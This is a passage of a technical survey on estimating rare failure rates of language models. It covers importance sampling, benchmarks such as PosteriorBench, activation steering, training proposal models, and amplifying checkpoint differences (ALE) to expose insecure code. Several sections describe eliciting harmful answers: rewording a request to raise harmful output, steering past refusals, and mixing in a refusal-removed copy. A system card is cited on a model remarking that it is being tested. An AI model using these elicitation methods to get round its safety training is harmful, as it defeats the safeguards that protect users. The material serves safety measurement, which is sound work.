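Suppose two answers show the behaviour fully, and the tested model gives them with probabilities 0.0009 and 0.0001, or 0.001 in total. A proposal that produces each of them half the time has ratios p/q of 0.0018 and 0.0002. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives a bound of 0.0006, below the true rate. A proposal that matched the 9-to-1 split would give exactly 0.001. Importance sampling uses the same ratios as weights, but averaging their logarithms gives a lower bound, not an estimate of the rate. A low bound may therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that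 the proposal is poor.

The agents build on *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which penalises prompts to which an ordinary language model assigns low probability. The penalty keeps the search away from gibberish like RARETRAP's. With a suitably weighted training objective, a perfectly trained agent would write each prompt in proportion to how often it precedes the target answer in the model's own distribution of text. This is the ideal proposal for importance sampling because every sample has the same importance weight, so such agents could in principle help estimate a probability over natural prompts. A real agent only approximates this proposal and may miss whole groups of prompts.

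The propensity bound applies to the prompts the agent wrote. A bound of 10% means the model shows the behaviour in at least a tenth of its answers to those prompts, on average. Turning this into a rate for users would again require knowing how often users write such prompts.

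## One prompt, many answers: estimating rare outputs

A developer can also keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a sampled answer fails. The reference distribution is then the model's own distribution over answers. Low failure rates of this kind are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when each was sampled 10,000 times.

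If importance sampling draws an answer y of L tokens from a proposal q instead of the model p, the weight is a product of L ratios:

w(y) = p(y)/q(y) = Π p(yₜ | earlier tokens)/q(yₜ | earlier tokens).

Small differences accumulate. If the proposal makes every token of a 100-token answer 10% more probable, the weight is 1.1^-100, or about 0.00007. As in the driving tests, the ideal proposal generates only failures, each in proportion to its original probability:

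p_S(y) = p(y)/p(S) if y is in S, and 0 otherwise.

Here S is the set of failing answers and p(S) is the probability of failure. Most methods for rare outputs try to approximate this distribution, called the posterior.

### A billion answers to check against

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how close such an approximation comes. The researchers took 20 short prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 million answers to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, stopping each answer after 50 tokens. A text search labels all one billion answers for seven behaviours, such as using a swear word, a Chinese character or the word "goblin", which stand in for more serious behaviours. From the 140 prompt-behaviour pairs, the researchers chose 21 tasks in which the behaviour occurs at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

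A hit is an answer that shows the behaviour. Even the rarest task has about 500 hits, so the relative error of its rate is below 5%. Xun and colleagues held back 250 hits per task as a reference. A method receives the model and a yes-or-no label for each answer, and it produces a proposal for generating answers. At least 10% of the proposal's answers must be hits, and each answer may take at most twice as much compute to generate as an ordinary one.

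Two Kullback–Leibler divergences compare the proposal's hits, whose distribution is q_S, with the true ones:

- Coverage: KL(p_S‖q_S), the average of ln(p_S(y)/q_S(y)) over true hits.
- Realism: KL(q_S‖p_S), the average of ln(q_S(y)/p_S(y)) over the proposal's hits.

Both divergences are zero for a perfect match. The coverage divergence is large if the proposal neglects hits the model would produce, and the realism divergence is large if the proposal favours hits the model would almost never write. Xun and colleagues cap each answer's contribution to the coverage divergence at 50, so a single missed answer can't determine the score.

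### A healthy sample that misses half the failures

The two divergences can differ widely. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and half of these answers are in English and half in French. A proposal gives harmful English answers in half of its attempts but harmful French ones only once in a million. Within each language, the proposal keeps the model's relative probabilities. The realism divergence is only 0.69, because the English hits are all things the model would write. The coverage divergence is 5.9, because French makes up half of the true hits but only two in a million of the proposal's hits.

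A sample of 1,000 answers from this proposal would contain about 500 English hits and almost certainly no French ones. Each English hit has a weight of 10^-6, so the estimate is 5 × 10^-7, half the true rate. A common check on the weights is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)²/Σ w²,

which equals the number of hits if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. Here it is 500 out of 500, the best possible result. In a sample large enough to include many French hits, whose weight is 0.5, the effective share would fall to about 8 in a million. If French accounted for 99.9% of the model's harmful answers, the sample of 1,000 would look just as healthy, but the estimate would be 1,000 times too low.

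Yang and colleagues demonstrate this problem with a toy event and a proposal that covers one side of the event and almost ignores the other. In the long run, the effective share of the hits is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is a divergence to which neglected hits contribute heavily. Most samples contained nothing from the neglected side, so they gave χ² estimates far below the true value. Estimates of the realism divergence were close to the true value, but this divergence can be low even when the proposal misses half of the event, as in the French example.

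The coverage divergence would reveal the gap, but measuring it requires true hits from a source other than the proposal. Even a known coverage divergence can lead us to sample too few answers. Xun and colleagues cite a rule that an accurate estimate requires about exp(coverage divergence)/(hit rate) answers. In the French example, the rule gives about 700, although a French hit appears only once in a million answers. The rule works when p_S/q_S is similar for most true hits, which isn't the case for a half-covered event.

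### Shifting the model's activations

Angell and colleagues create a proposal by activation steering. They record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more common without any training. Two further settings keep the proposal close to the original model:

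- Mixing: the probability of each token is (1 − α) times its probability under the steered model plus α times its probability under the original.
- Switching: the steered model writes only the first few tokens, and the original model finishes the answer. The later tokens have a ratio of 1, so they add nothing to the variation of the weights.

A version of the cross-entropy method tunes the steering strength, α and the switching point on a tenth of the requests. The same settings then apply to every request.

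Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The evidence for rates that low is weak because they checked their estimates against samples of only 10,000 ordinary answers. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, such a sample contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. They also excluded requests whose samples contained no harmful answers, so the remaining counts for the rarest failures tend to be too high. The saving is better supported for rates near 1 in 1,000, where each sample contains about ten harmful answers.

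The method made it practical to test how much the wording of a request matters. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was 9 × 10^-7. Another model then reworded the request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training, and the most harmful version had a rate of 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates often produce harmful answers, though it could not have confirmed the original request's much lower rate. A low rate on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low when the same question is worded differently.

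### Changing the model's weights

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. A developer who has fine-tuned a model already has two sets of weights that could be used in this way, but here the training has no other purpose. In each of 300 rounds, the copy writes 128 answers, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the average of

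graded score − λ × Σ KL(q‖p at token t).

The graded score pushes the copy towards the event. The second term adds up how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's at each token of the answer. The algorithm raises λ when the effective sample size falls below a target and lowers λ when it is above. Using the effective sample size this way is reasonable because here it only has to detect instability in the observed weights.

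In the main tests, GPT-2 Small continues the words "Once upon a time", and the event is that a chosen token appears somewhere in the continuation. The graded score is the average log-probability of that token. For ten events with rates between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token continuations, about 1,100 answers were typically enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, while ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. With training included, the reduction was about 950-fold. For 60 events with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-7, 128 answers after training typically kept 95% of estimates within a factor of 15.

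Training is not worthwhile for more common events. In one set of tests, three words had to appear in a given order within ten tokens:

| Words in order | Rate | Saving in answers | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 12× | 0.017× |
| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 113× | 0.42× |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10^-5 | 388× | 1.4× |
| the, was, village | 5.7 × 10^-6 | 1,020× | 7.6× |
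| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2,090× | 35× |

When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving including training was 11-fold. The proposal has to cover every order in this case, which makes the weights harder to control.

The true rates come from a shortcut that works only for events like these. At each position in an ordinary answer, the model assigns some probability to the target token, whether or not it picks that token. Summing these probabilities up to the token's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate of the token's rate from each answer. With about a million answers, the shortcut gave a rate of 4 × 10^-9 with a relative error of 0.74%. With only 128 answers and no training, its error would be about 66%, and the same answers would provide estimates for every token in the vocabulary. The tests show that Iterative Unalignment can handle very rare events,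 but a developer interested in single tokens would be better off with the shortcut.

A similar shortcut could help measure capability damage on multiple-choice questions. A developer could sample the model's reasoning many times and average the probability that it then gives a wrong letter, instead of counting wrong letters. This would save many samples if the model usually reasons well but occasionally chooses the wrong letter at the end. It would help little if the errors come from rare mistakes in the reasoning.

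### Rewriting the ends of answers

Markov-chain sampling needs no separate proposal model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete answer, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. An acceptance rule then decides whether to keep the new version. In the long run, the chain visits each answer in proportion to

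p(y) × exp(b × φ(y)),

where φ(y) is a graded score and b sets the strength of the bias. Because the model itself writes the new ending, its probabilities cancel out of the rule. For answers of equal length, what remains is the same kind of rule as in simulated annealing: the chain always accepts a higher score and sometimes accepts a lower one.

A single value of b explores only part of the range of scores, so Dorman and colleagues run the chain at ten strengths in each direction. They combine the results with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from computational chemistry. Each biased distribution has an unknown scale factor, and the method solves for all the factors together, using the scores that neighbouring distributions share. The researchers then use the factors to reweight every answer to the original distribution. The whole procedure requires only the model's text,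 so it can work on some commercial models.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple children's stories, scoring each story with a readability index that rises with word and sentence length. With about as many generated tokens as 4 million ordinary stories, the chains gave estimates for scores far rarer than ordinary sampling could measure. Some of the least readable stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet the model gave them a fairly high probability. Using only half of each chain changed some estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%. The researchers conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude, but they have no independent values to check against.

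Yang and colleagues ran the method on five single-token events with known rates, using 128,000 answers for each. It estimated 6.0 × 10^-4 for a true rate of 6.2 × 10^-4, and 7.4 × 10^-6 for a true rate of 1.1 × 10^-5. It found no hits for the three events with rates below 2 in a million. The chain rewrites only the ending of an answer at each step, so it can take a very long time to reach an isolated group of failures. Yang and colleagues used the same bias strengths for all five events, and tuning them might have improved the results.

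### Giving promising beginnings more samples

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model, but they redistribute the effort while the answers are still incomplete. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, works as follows:

1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer to the next checkpoint.
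3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Decide how many answers each group should have. Fill each group with copies of its members, chosen at random in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 95 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and 5 look suspicious. The method continues 50 copies from each group. Each harmless copy has a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019, and each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001. If four suspicious copies end in failure and no harmless ones do, the estimated failure rate is 0.004. With 100 ordinary answers, the smallest possible estimate above zero would be 0.01.

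The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, because step 4 preserves each group's total weight. Poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues show that the variance comes from how much the chance of failure changes between checkpoints and how much it differs within a group. They use the model's internal activations to form the groups, and report better efficiency than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks. The method can help only if the beginning of an answer helps predict how it will end. If a single unexpected token near the end causes the failure, extra copies of particular beginnings don't help.

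The samples also remain useful if the developer changes the definition of failure, because relabelling the same finished answers gives an unbiased estimate of the new rate. A proposal trained for the old definition, however, may hardly ever produce the new kind of failure.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo adds a learned guide, called a twist, to this kind of copying. The twist estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to end in failure, and the sampler multiplies each next-token probability by that estimate. With a perfect twist, the sampler would sample exactly from p_S. But the perfect twist's value before the first token is the failure probability itself, so finding that twist would already solve the problem. In 2026, Xun and colleagues described an adaptive multilevel version that trains the twist on answers with progressively higher classifier scores. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler,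 untrained version that looked two tokens ahead. On ten events rarer than one in a million, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary sampling because the copies concentrated on a few beginnings.

### Cheap proposals and faithful ones

PosteriorBench compares several kinds of proposal on equal terms. Some need no training, such as activation steering, a fixed instruction to show the behaviour, and the best of many system prompts written by another model. Others train the model, which takes more compute. The simplest of these samples ordinary answers until it has enough that show the behaviour, then fine-tunes the model on those.

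The table shows one task. The prompt is a question about what "get sandbagged" means, and an answer is a hit if it contains a particular swear word. The true hit rate is 5.6 × 10^-5.

| Proposal | Coverage divergence | Realism divergence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true hits | 3.1 | 4.3 | 18% |
| Fixed instruction | 16.3 | 23.1 | 17% |
| System prompt chosen for realism | 25.1 | 25.2 | 28% |
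| System prompt chosen for hit rate | 29.3 | 28.9 | 92% |
| Activation steering | 50.0 | 47.3 | 20% |

True hits typically explain the phrase and happen to use the swear word in doing so. The system prompt chosen for realism produced answers that shouted abuse at the user, and steering produced near-gibberish. The prompt with the highest hit rate was worse on both divergences than the one chosen for realism, as was also true on average across tasks.

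Across the 21 tasks, the low-compute methods stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, while both divergences were still high. Fine-tuning on true hits matched them after about a million runs and continued to improve. Five more elaborate training methods from earlier work did no better than this simple one with the same compute, except that one was slightly better on realism when given the most compute. These five methods learn from hits they find during training, and they found too few on the rarest tasks. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is both efficient and faithful. They did not test Iterative Unalignment, Markov-chain sampling or Weighted Ensemble.

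Steering did much worse here than the results of Angell and colleagues suggest. It reached the required hit rate on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other 9, including all those about goblins and mentions of ChatGPT. One likely reason is that a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses a request, so a small push at the start is enough to get a harmful answer, whereas mentioning a goblin requires a change of subject. Mixing in the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, lowered both divergences for every method Xun and colleagues tried it on.

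Xun and colleagues also used the proposals to estimate the failure rates, using 960 answers per proposal. Estimates from the best system prompts were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning with the largest budget, about 4 million runs, reduced the error to a factor of about four. Most proposals that would have needed more than 960 answers gave estimates that were too low.

A developer who wants only the rate does not need to fine-tune. About 3 million of those 4 million runs are ordinary answers, sampled to find hits for training. Even on the rarest task, they would contain about 30 hits, so counting the hits gives the rate with a relative error of 18%. The fine-tuned model is more useful as a source of further examples. On the swear-word task, it produces a hit about every 6 answers, compared with every 18,000 for the original model.

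Requiring a 10% hit rate also makes the benchmark harder than rate estimation needs to be, and a less aggressive proposal can be better. When Xun and colleagues lowered the requirement to 1%, the average divergences for fine-tuning with about 500,000 runs fell by more than half, from 10.0 to 4.6 for coverage and from 17.2 to 7.4 for realism.

Rates are harder to estimate for longer answers and more complex behaviours. Xun and colleagues tested two behaviours that only a language model could judge, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens: encouraging the user to commit suicide and claiming to have a physical body. These behaviours occurred at rates of 2.2 × 10^-4 and 8.6 × 10^-4, well above those of the rarest tasks. Every method still did worse on them than on the main benchmark, partly because the divergences add up over the tokens of an answer.

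### Whether failures come in degrees

Researchers disagree about what information a search will have. Weighted Ensemble defines failure as a score above a threshold. Dorman and colleagues bias their chains with a graded score, and write that rare yes-or-no properties will need a smoothly varying substitute. Xun and colleagues give methods only a yes-or-no label, because they think most real behaviours either happen or don't, such as an agent trying to hack a website. A graded score has to be designed carefully for each behaviour, so they think a method that succeeds with one may not work on complex failures.

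Yang and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the failure as a yes-or-no event and using a separate graded score only to guide training. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes a database, the score could reward any attempt to issue the delete command. Attempts without permission would waste some samples but leave the estimate unbiased. A score that did not cover some ways of deleting the database would be worse, because the proposal might never produce them.

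This separation makes graded scores easier to find, but most of the evidence for it comes from ideal scores. For a single token, that token's log-probability is an almost perfect guide. In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce one word and used it to estimate the rates of related events. The estimates were less accurate when an event allowed alternative words or required additional ones.

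With only yes-or-no labels, a method has nothing to learn from until it finds its first hit. System prompts avoid this problem because their author knows the behaviour, which is itself outside information. PosteriorBench therefore measures what methods can do without a graded score, and its results don't rule out better performance with a good one.

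## Fine-tuned code models: estimating failure rates from two checkpoints

Iterative Unalignment trains a second model solely to produce failures, but a developer who has just fine-tuned a model already has two checkpoints, the versions from before and after training. The difference between their token probabilities shows what the training changed. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) exaggerate this difference until failures are common enough to count, then work backwards to estimate the failure rate of each checkpoint. The idea comes from a technique for finding behaviours that training has introduced.

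### Amplifying a change to find its effects

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in August 2025, describes that technique. Both models run on the same text, and the program samples each next token from

amplified logits = modified logits + α × (modified logits − base logits).

If training raised one token's logit from 1 to 1.5 and left the others unchanged, the amplified logit at α = 4 is 3.5. The token's odds are then e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as in the modified model.

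Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said she was fed up with her husband and asked what to do, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, one in 30 was. Another test followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning that eventually made it comply with a harmful request in 1% of samples. After 5% of the training, the model still refused in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version complied in one in 25.

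Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model remarked more often that it was being tested and was blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against sycophancy (agreeing too readily) and suggests that more of this training could make the model rude.

These tests find behaviours but don't show how common they are, as Goodfire points out. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) used amplification to recover false facts that fine-tuning had planted in models. It also recovered a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom another model had invented while writing the training documents. She appeared in 0.5% of one set of training documents about baking, but in 49% of the amplified texts.

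Amplification can also miss a behaviour. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the text may become incoherent before the relevant tokens are likely enough for the program to sample.

### Extending a line to the rare end

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, May 2026) uses the same arithmetic to estimate failure rates. The paper mixes the logits of Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with those of a copy whose ability to refuse has been largely removed. As the original model's share grows, the logarithm of the rate at which the mixture complies with a harmful request falls roughly linearly, as long as the rate is below 50%. If the rate is 10%, 1% and 0.1% when the original's share is 40%, 50% and 60%, extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 10^-7 for the original model.

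Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to distinguish requests that the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would always refuse. It did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. However, this doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate, because the test depends only on how the method ranks the requests. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the result unchanged.

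Reichherzer and colleagues did check the rates, and their method, ALE, needs only one labelled batch of samples instead of several.

### A path through both checkpoints

The running example is a Python function that compares a user's token with a secret one. An ordinary equality test can take longer when more of the user's token is right, which helps an attacker guess the secret piece by piece. The secure solution is a library function that takes the same time in every case. Qwen3-8B writes the missing comparison, and a short program parses the code and labels an ordinary equality test as a failure.

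The base model rarely fails here, and the researchers fine-tuned it to fail even less. Two thousand samples from either model usually contain no failures. It took a few hundred thousand samples in total to establish that the fine-tuning had helped.

ALE starts from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a possible next token u after the text so far, h:

d(u | h) = log p_base(u | h) − log p_fine-tuned(u | h).

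This defines a whole family of models:

log p_α(u | h) = log p_base(u | h) + α × d(u | h) − log Z_α(h).

The last term rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The formula gives the base model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = −1. When α is positive, it moves past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. Since the fine-tuning made insecure comparisons less likely, reversing it should make them more likely.

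### A rate and a slope from one batch

Extending a line back to the two checkpoints requires the failure rate at an amplified point and the slope of the log failure rate there. Pernice and Aranguri's method fits the slope to several batches, while ALE calculates it from the failures in a single batch.

The failure rate P(α) is the total probability of all failing answers. Each answer y has a score, which measures how fast its log-probability rises with α:

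G(y) = Σ [d(yₜ | hₜ) − average of d under p_α at that position], summed over the tokens of y.

The derivative of P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) × G(y) over all failing answers. To get the slope of log P(α), divide this sum by P(α). The factor p_α(y)/P(α) is the probability of answer y among the failures, so

slope of log P(α) = average score of the failing answers.

The sampled failures provide an estimate of this average. Calculating their scores requires no further model runs, because the program already computed both models' probabilities while sampling. The estimate for another point β on the path is then

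P(β) ≈ P(α*) × exp[(β − α*) × slope],

where α* is the point at which the batch was drawn.

In the running example, α* is 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The failure rate is therefore 12.1%, with a relative error of about 8%. The base model is 4.5 units away and the fine-tuned model 5.5. With a slope of 1.7, chosen here for illustration, the estimates would be

- base model: 0.121 × exp(−4.5 × 1.7) = 5.8 × 10^-5;
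- fine-tuned model: 0.121 × exp(−5.5 × 1.7) = 1.1 × 10^-5.

Small errors in the slope matter much more than the 8% error in the rate. If the true slope were 1.6, the fine-tuned model's rate would be 1.7 times higher.

The researchers first fitted a line through four batches, 4,096 samples in total. For both models, its estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, which had used about 87 times as many samples. They acknowledge that this accuracy was partly luck.

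The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, with weights p_β(y)/p_α*(y). This estimate works even if the log failure rate isn't linear, but it needs good coverage.

### Choosing where to measure

The line bends when failures become very common, because no rate can exceed 100%. Suppose an answer is a single token, either safe or insecure. The base model gives the insecure token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the fine-tuned model 1 in 10,000. The table shows what the line would give from three starting points, without any sampling error:

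| Measured at | Failure rate there | Slope | Estimate for base model (true: 0.0010) | Estimate for fine-tuned model (true: 0.00010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1.0% | 2.28 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
| α = 2 | 9.1% | 2.09 | 0.0014 | 0.00017 |
| α = 3 | 50% | 1.15 | 0.016 | 0.0050 |

At α = 3, the estimates are 16 and 50 times too high. Reweighting would be exact at all three points because there is only one way to fail. Extrapolation therefore works best where failures are common enough to count but the curve is still straight.

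Finding this place by labelling samples at many points would use up the labels ALE is meant to save. Instead, ALE measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(α) between the amplified model's answers and the base model's, which requires only token probabilities. The divergence has three parts:

D(α) = B(P, q) + P × K_fail + (1 − P) × K_pass.

Here P is the failure rate at α, q is the base model's failure rate, and B(P, q) is the divergence between two coins that land on "failure" with probabilities P and q. K_fail and K_pass measure how much the failing and passing answers have changed. ALE ignores these two terms. If the amplified model always fails, P is 1 and the remaining term equals −ln q. A divergence that levels off at 9.2 would suggest that the base model's failure rate is e^-9.2, or about 1 in 10,000. ALE can then use this q to convert every measured divergence into a rough failure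 rate.

The rough rates are too inaccurate to report. If the amplified model used only one spelling of the failure, and that spelling accounted for a tenth of the base model's failures, the divergence would level off 2.3 units higher and the suggested base rate would be ten times too low. But ALE uses the rates only to locate where the curve is straight. It finds stretches where their logarithm rises steadily and takes the upper end of the highest such stretch. In the running example, 128 unlabelled samples at each point gave a stretch from 3.0 to 4.5, the same one the researchers had picked by eye from labelled data.

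The accuracy of extrapolation depends on the measuring point. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the point up by one unit in 18 test cases, only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates stayed within a factor of three of the direct count. When they moved it down by two units, 29 did, although four others had no estimate. Reweighting still worked when the point moved up by two units, but at three units one estimate was 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99% of that estimate at two units, and the new batch did not contain that answer.

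### Accuracy on 41 failure rates

The main evaluation compares ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, each based on at least five observed failures. Twenty-nine of these rates are for short expressions like the one in the running example, and the other 12 are for whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to test whether it works and whether it is secure. The base model failed the CWEval tasks too often to be useful for testing rare-event estimation, so the researchers used an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run as the two ends of the path.

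Extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of 41 cases, for rates down to a few in 100,000. The table also includes a method that labels 128 samples at each of several points, picks a proposal using Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy criterion, and reweights a new batch. "Typical error" is the median factor by which an estimate was too high or too low, and "spread" is the factor by which the ratios of estimate to count vary.

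| Task | Method | Typical error | Spread | Labelled samples | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions | ALE, extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 14,300 | 50,200 |
| | ALE, reweighting | 1.35 | 1.55 | 14,300 | 50,200 |
| | Labelled search, reweighting | 1.19 | 1.32 | 56,100 | 56,100 |
| Whole functions | ALE, extrapolation | 1.39 | 2.36 | 7,200 | 19,000 |
| | ALE, reweighting | 1.30 | 6.25 | 7,200 | 19,000 |
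| | Labelled search, reweighting | 1.42 | 4.10 | 20,700 | 20,700 |

ALE needs about a quarter to a third as many labels as the labelled search, but almost as many samples. This saves a lot if a person or an expensive model has to judge every answer, but little in these tests, where a program judges them.

With the same number of labels, a line fitted through four batches was typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE. Direct sampling did far worse. With 1,024 samples per rate, the samples for 30 of the 49 short-expression rates contained no failures.

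Requiring five observed failures leaves out the rarest events, where the method would be most useful and where its accuracy is unknown. The 41 rates also exclude a task for which ALE gave no estimate, because 698 of the 1,024 amplified samples had failed and a rule excludes batches that fail more than half the time. Without that rule, extrapolation would have been 11 and 71 times too high for the two checkpoints, while reweighting would have been off by at most 6%. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after they had the direct counts for that task. The rule is sensible, but without it the score would have been 37 out of 43.

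### When amplification produces the wrong failures

The functions can fail in several ways, and amplification does not reproduce all of them. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures, ignoring differences in spacing. The table gives each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal.

| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Labelled search |
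|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8.0 × 10^-5 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Login tokens, later | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| Encryption, earlier | 3.9 × 10^-3 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key size, later | 9.0 × 10^-5 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
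| Text patterns, later | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

For the later encryption checkpoint, the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true failure rate. The amplified batch contained 309 failures, but none of the 21 programs that had failed in the direct count was among them. The 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so the estimate looked precise even though it was almost 80 times too low. The missed programs correspond to the crashes on the left in the gust example.

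Extrapolation was much more accurate here, but partly by coincidence. The same batch gave an estimate five times too high for the earlier encryption checkpoint. The line also overestimated the fall in the failure rate between the two checkpoints, at about 125-fold compared with 33-fold in the direct counts. These two errors nearly cancelled at the later checkpoint.

The file conversion task also shows a weakness in the judge. The function reads a YAML file, and the fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe loader, which refuses to run code hidden in the file. All 13 failures in the direct counts for steps 8 and 9 used the safe loader and failed the security test only because they didn't catch the error it raised on a malicious file. Amplification reverses the training, so it mainly brings back the unsafe loader, which is a different failure. The good estimate at step 8 was therefore probably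 partly luck, and the extrapolated estimate at step 9 was eight times too low.

Extrapolation and reweighting can give the same wrong estimate. Suppose the fine-tuned model uses the unsafe loader once in a million answers and fails to catch the error once in 10,000. Amplification raises the rate of the first failure to one in 100 and leaves the second unchanged. A batch of 1,024 samples then contains about ten unsafe loaders and probably no uncaught errors. Both methods would estimate a total failure rate of around one in a million, which is about 100 times too low. ALE reports the reweighted estimate as a cross-check, but agreement between the two estimates doesn't rule out a kind of failure that the sample missed.

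Measuring coverage is also expensive. The 21 directly counted failures for the later encryption checkpoint took 175,000 samples.

### Turning the method towards damage

The accuracy tests all concern failures that fine-tuning was meant to suppress, so ALE amplifies away from the fine-tuned model. Capability damage is a failure that the modification made more common, and measuring it requires the opposite direction:

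d(u | h) = log p_modified(u | h) − log p_base(u | h).

With this sign, α = 0 is still the base model, but α = 1 is the modified model and values above 1 amplify the modification, as in Goodfire's technique. A developer would measure the rate of wrong answers at, say, α = 3 and extrapolate back to 1 and 0.

In an appendix to the ALE paper, Reichherzer and colleagues compared three checkpoints trained to write secure code with three trained to write insecure code, reversing the sign for the insecure ones. When they plotted failure rate against divergence from the base model, all six curves roughly coincided over four orders of magnitude. This suggests that the unlabelled scan can also find a good measuring point in the direction needed for damage, but the comparison did not test whether the resulting estimates are accurate.

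Accidental damage may also be harder to amplify than a failure the model was trained to produce. If training on legal texts slightly weakened a model's arithmetic, amplifying the difference between the two checkpoints might fill its answers with legal language long before arithmetic errors became common. A judge that marked these answers as wrong would count failures that the fine-tuned model never produces.

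The extrapolated estimates also can't establish that damage occurred. ALE gives an estimate only if the slope is positive, and a positive slope always makes the modified model look worse than the base model. In the original direction, the same requirement means that ALE's estimates always show fine-tuning reducing the failure rate. Reweighting doesn't fix the direction of the change in advance, so a developer could use it to check that direction when coverage is good.

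No one has tested ALE on unlearned models. It would add little for many known knowledge holes, where the model fails so often that a few direct samples are enough. Some of these models already repeat a single word, and amplification would probably produce only more gibberish.

All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short code, with expressions limited to 48 tokens and functions typically under 100. In longer answers, the changes that the scan ignores could be larger, and the importance weights would vary more. The method also needs the full next-token probabilities of both models, which a developer has but an outside user of a commercial model usually doesn't.

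Every estimate was for a fixed prompt. The formula for the slope also works when prompts are drawn at random, because α does not affect how likely a prompt is. But for the same reason, amplification cannot make the affected prompts more common. If damage is confined to one prompt in 100,000, a batch of 1,024 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including an affected prompt.

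## Forecasting deployment failures from small evaluations

When only a few prompts cause failures, a developer can extrapolate from a small sample instead of searching for those prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt in the sample comes to causing a failure. They use the highest values to forecast how close the worst prompt would come among many more prompts.

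### Extending the tail of a sample

The measure is r(x), the share of sampled answers to prompt x that fail. One answer per prompt may reveal no failures at all, but r(x) still distinguishes a prompt that fails once in a million attempts from one that fails once in a thousand. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate r(x) for every prompt in the sample.
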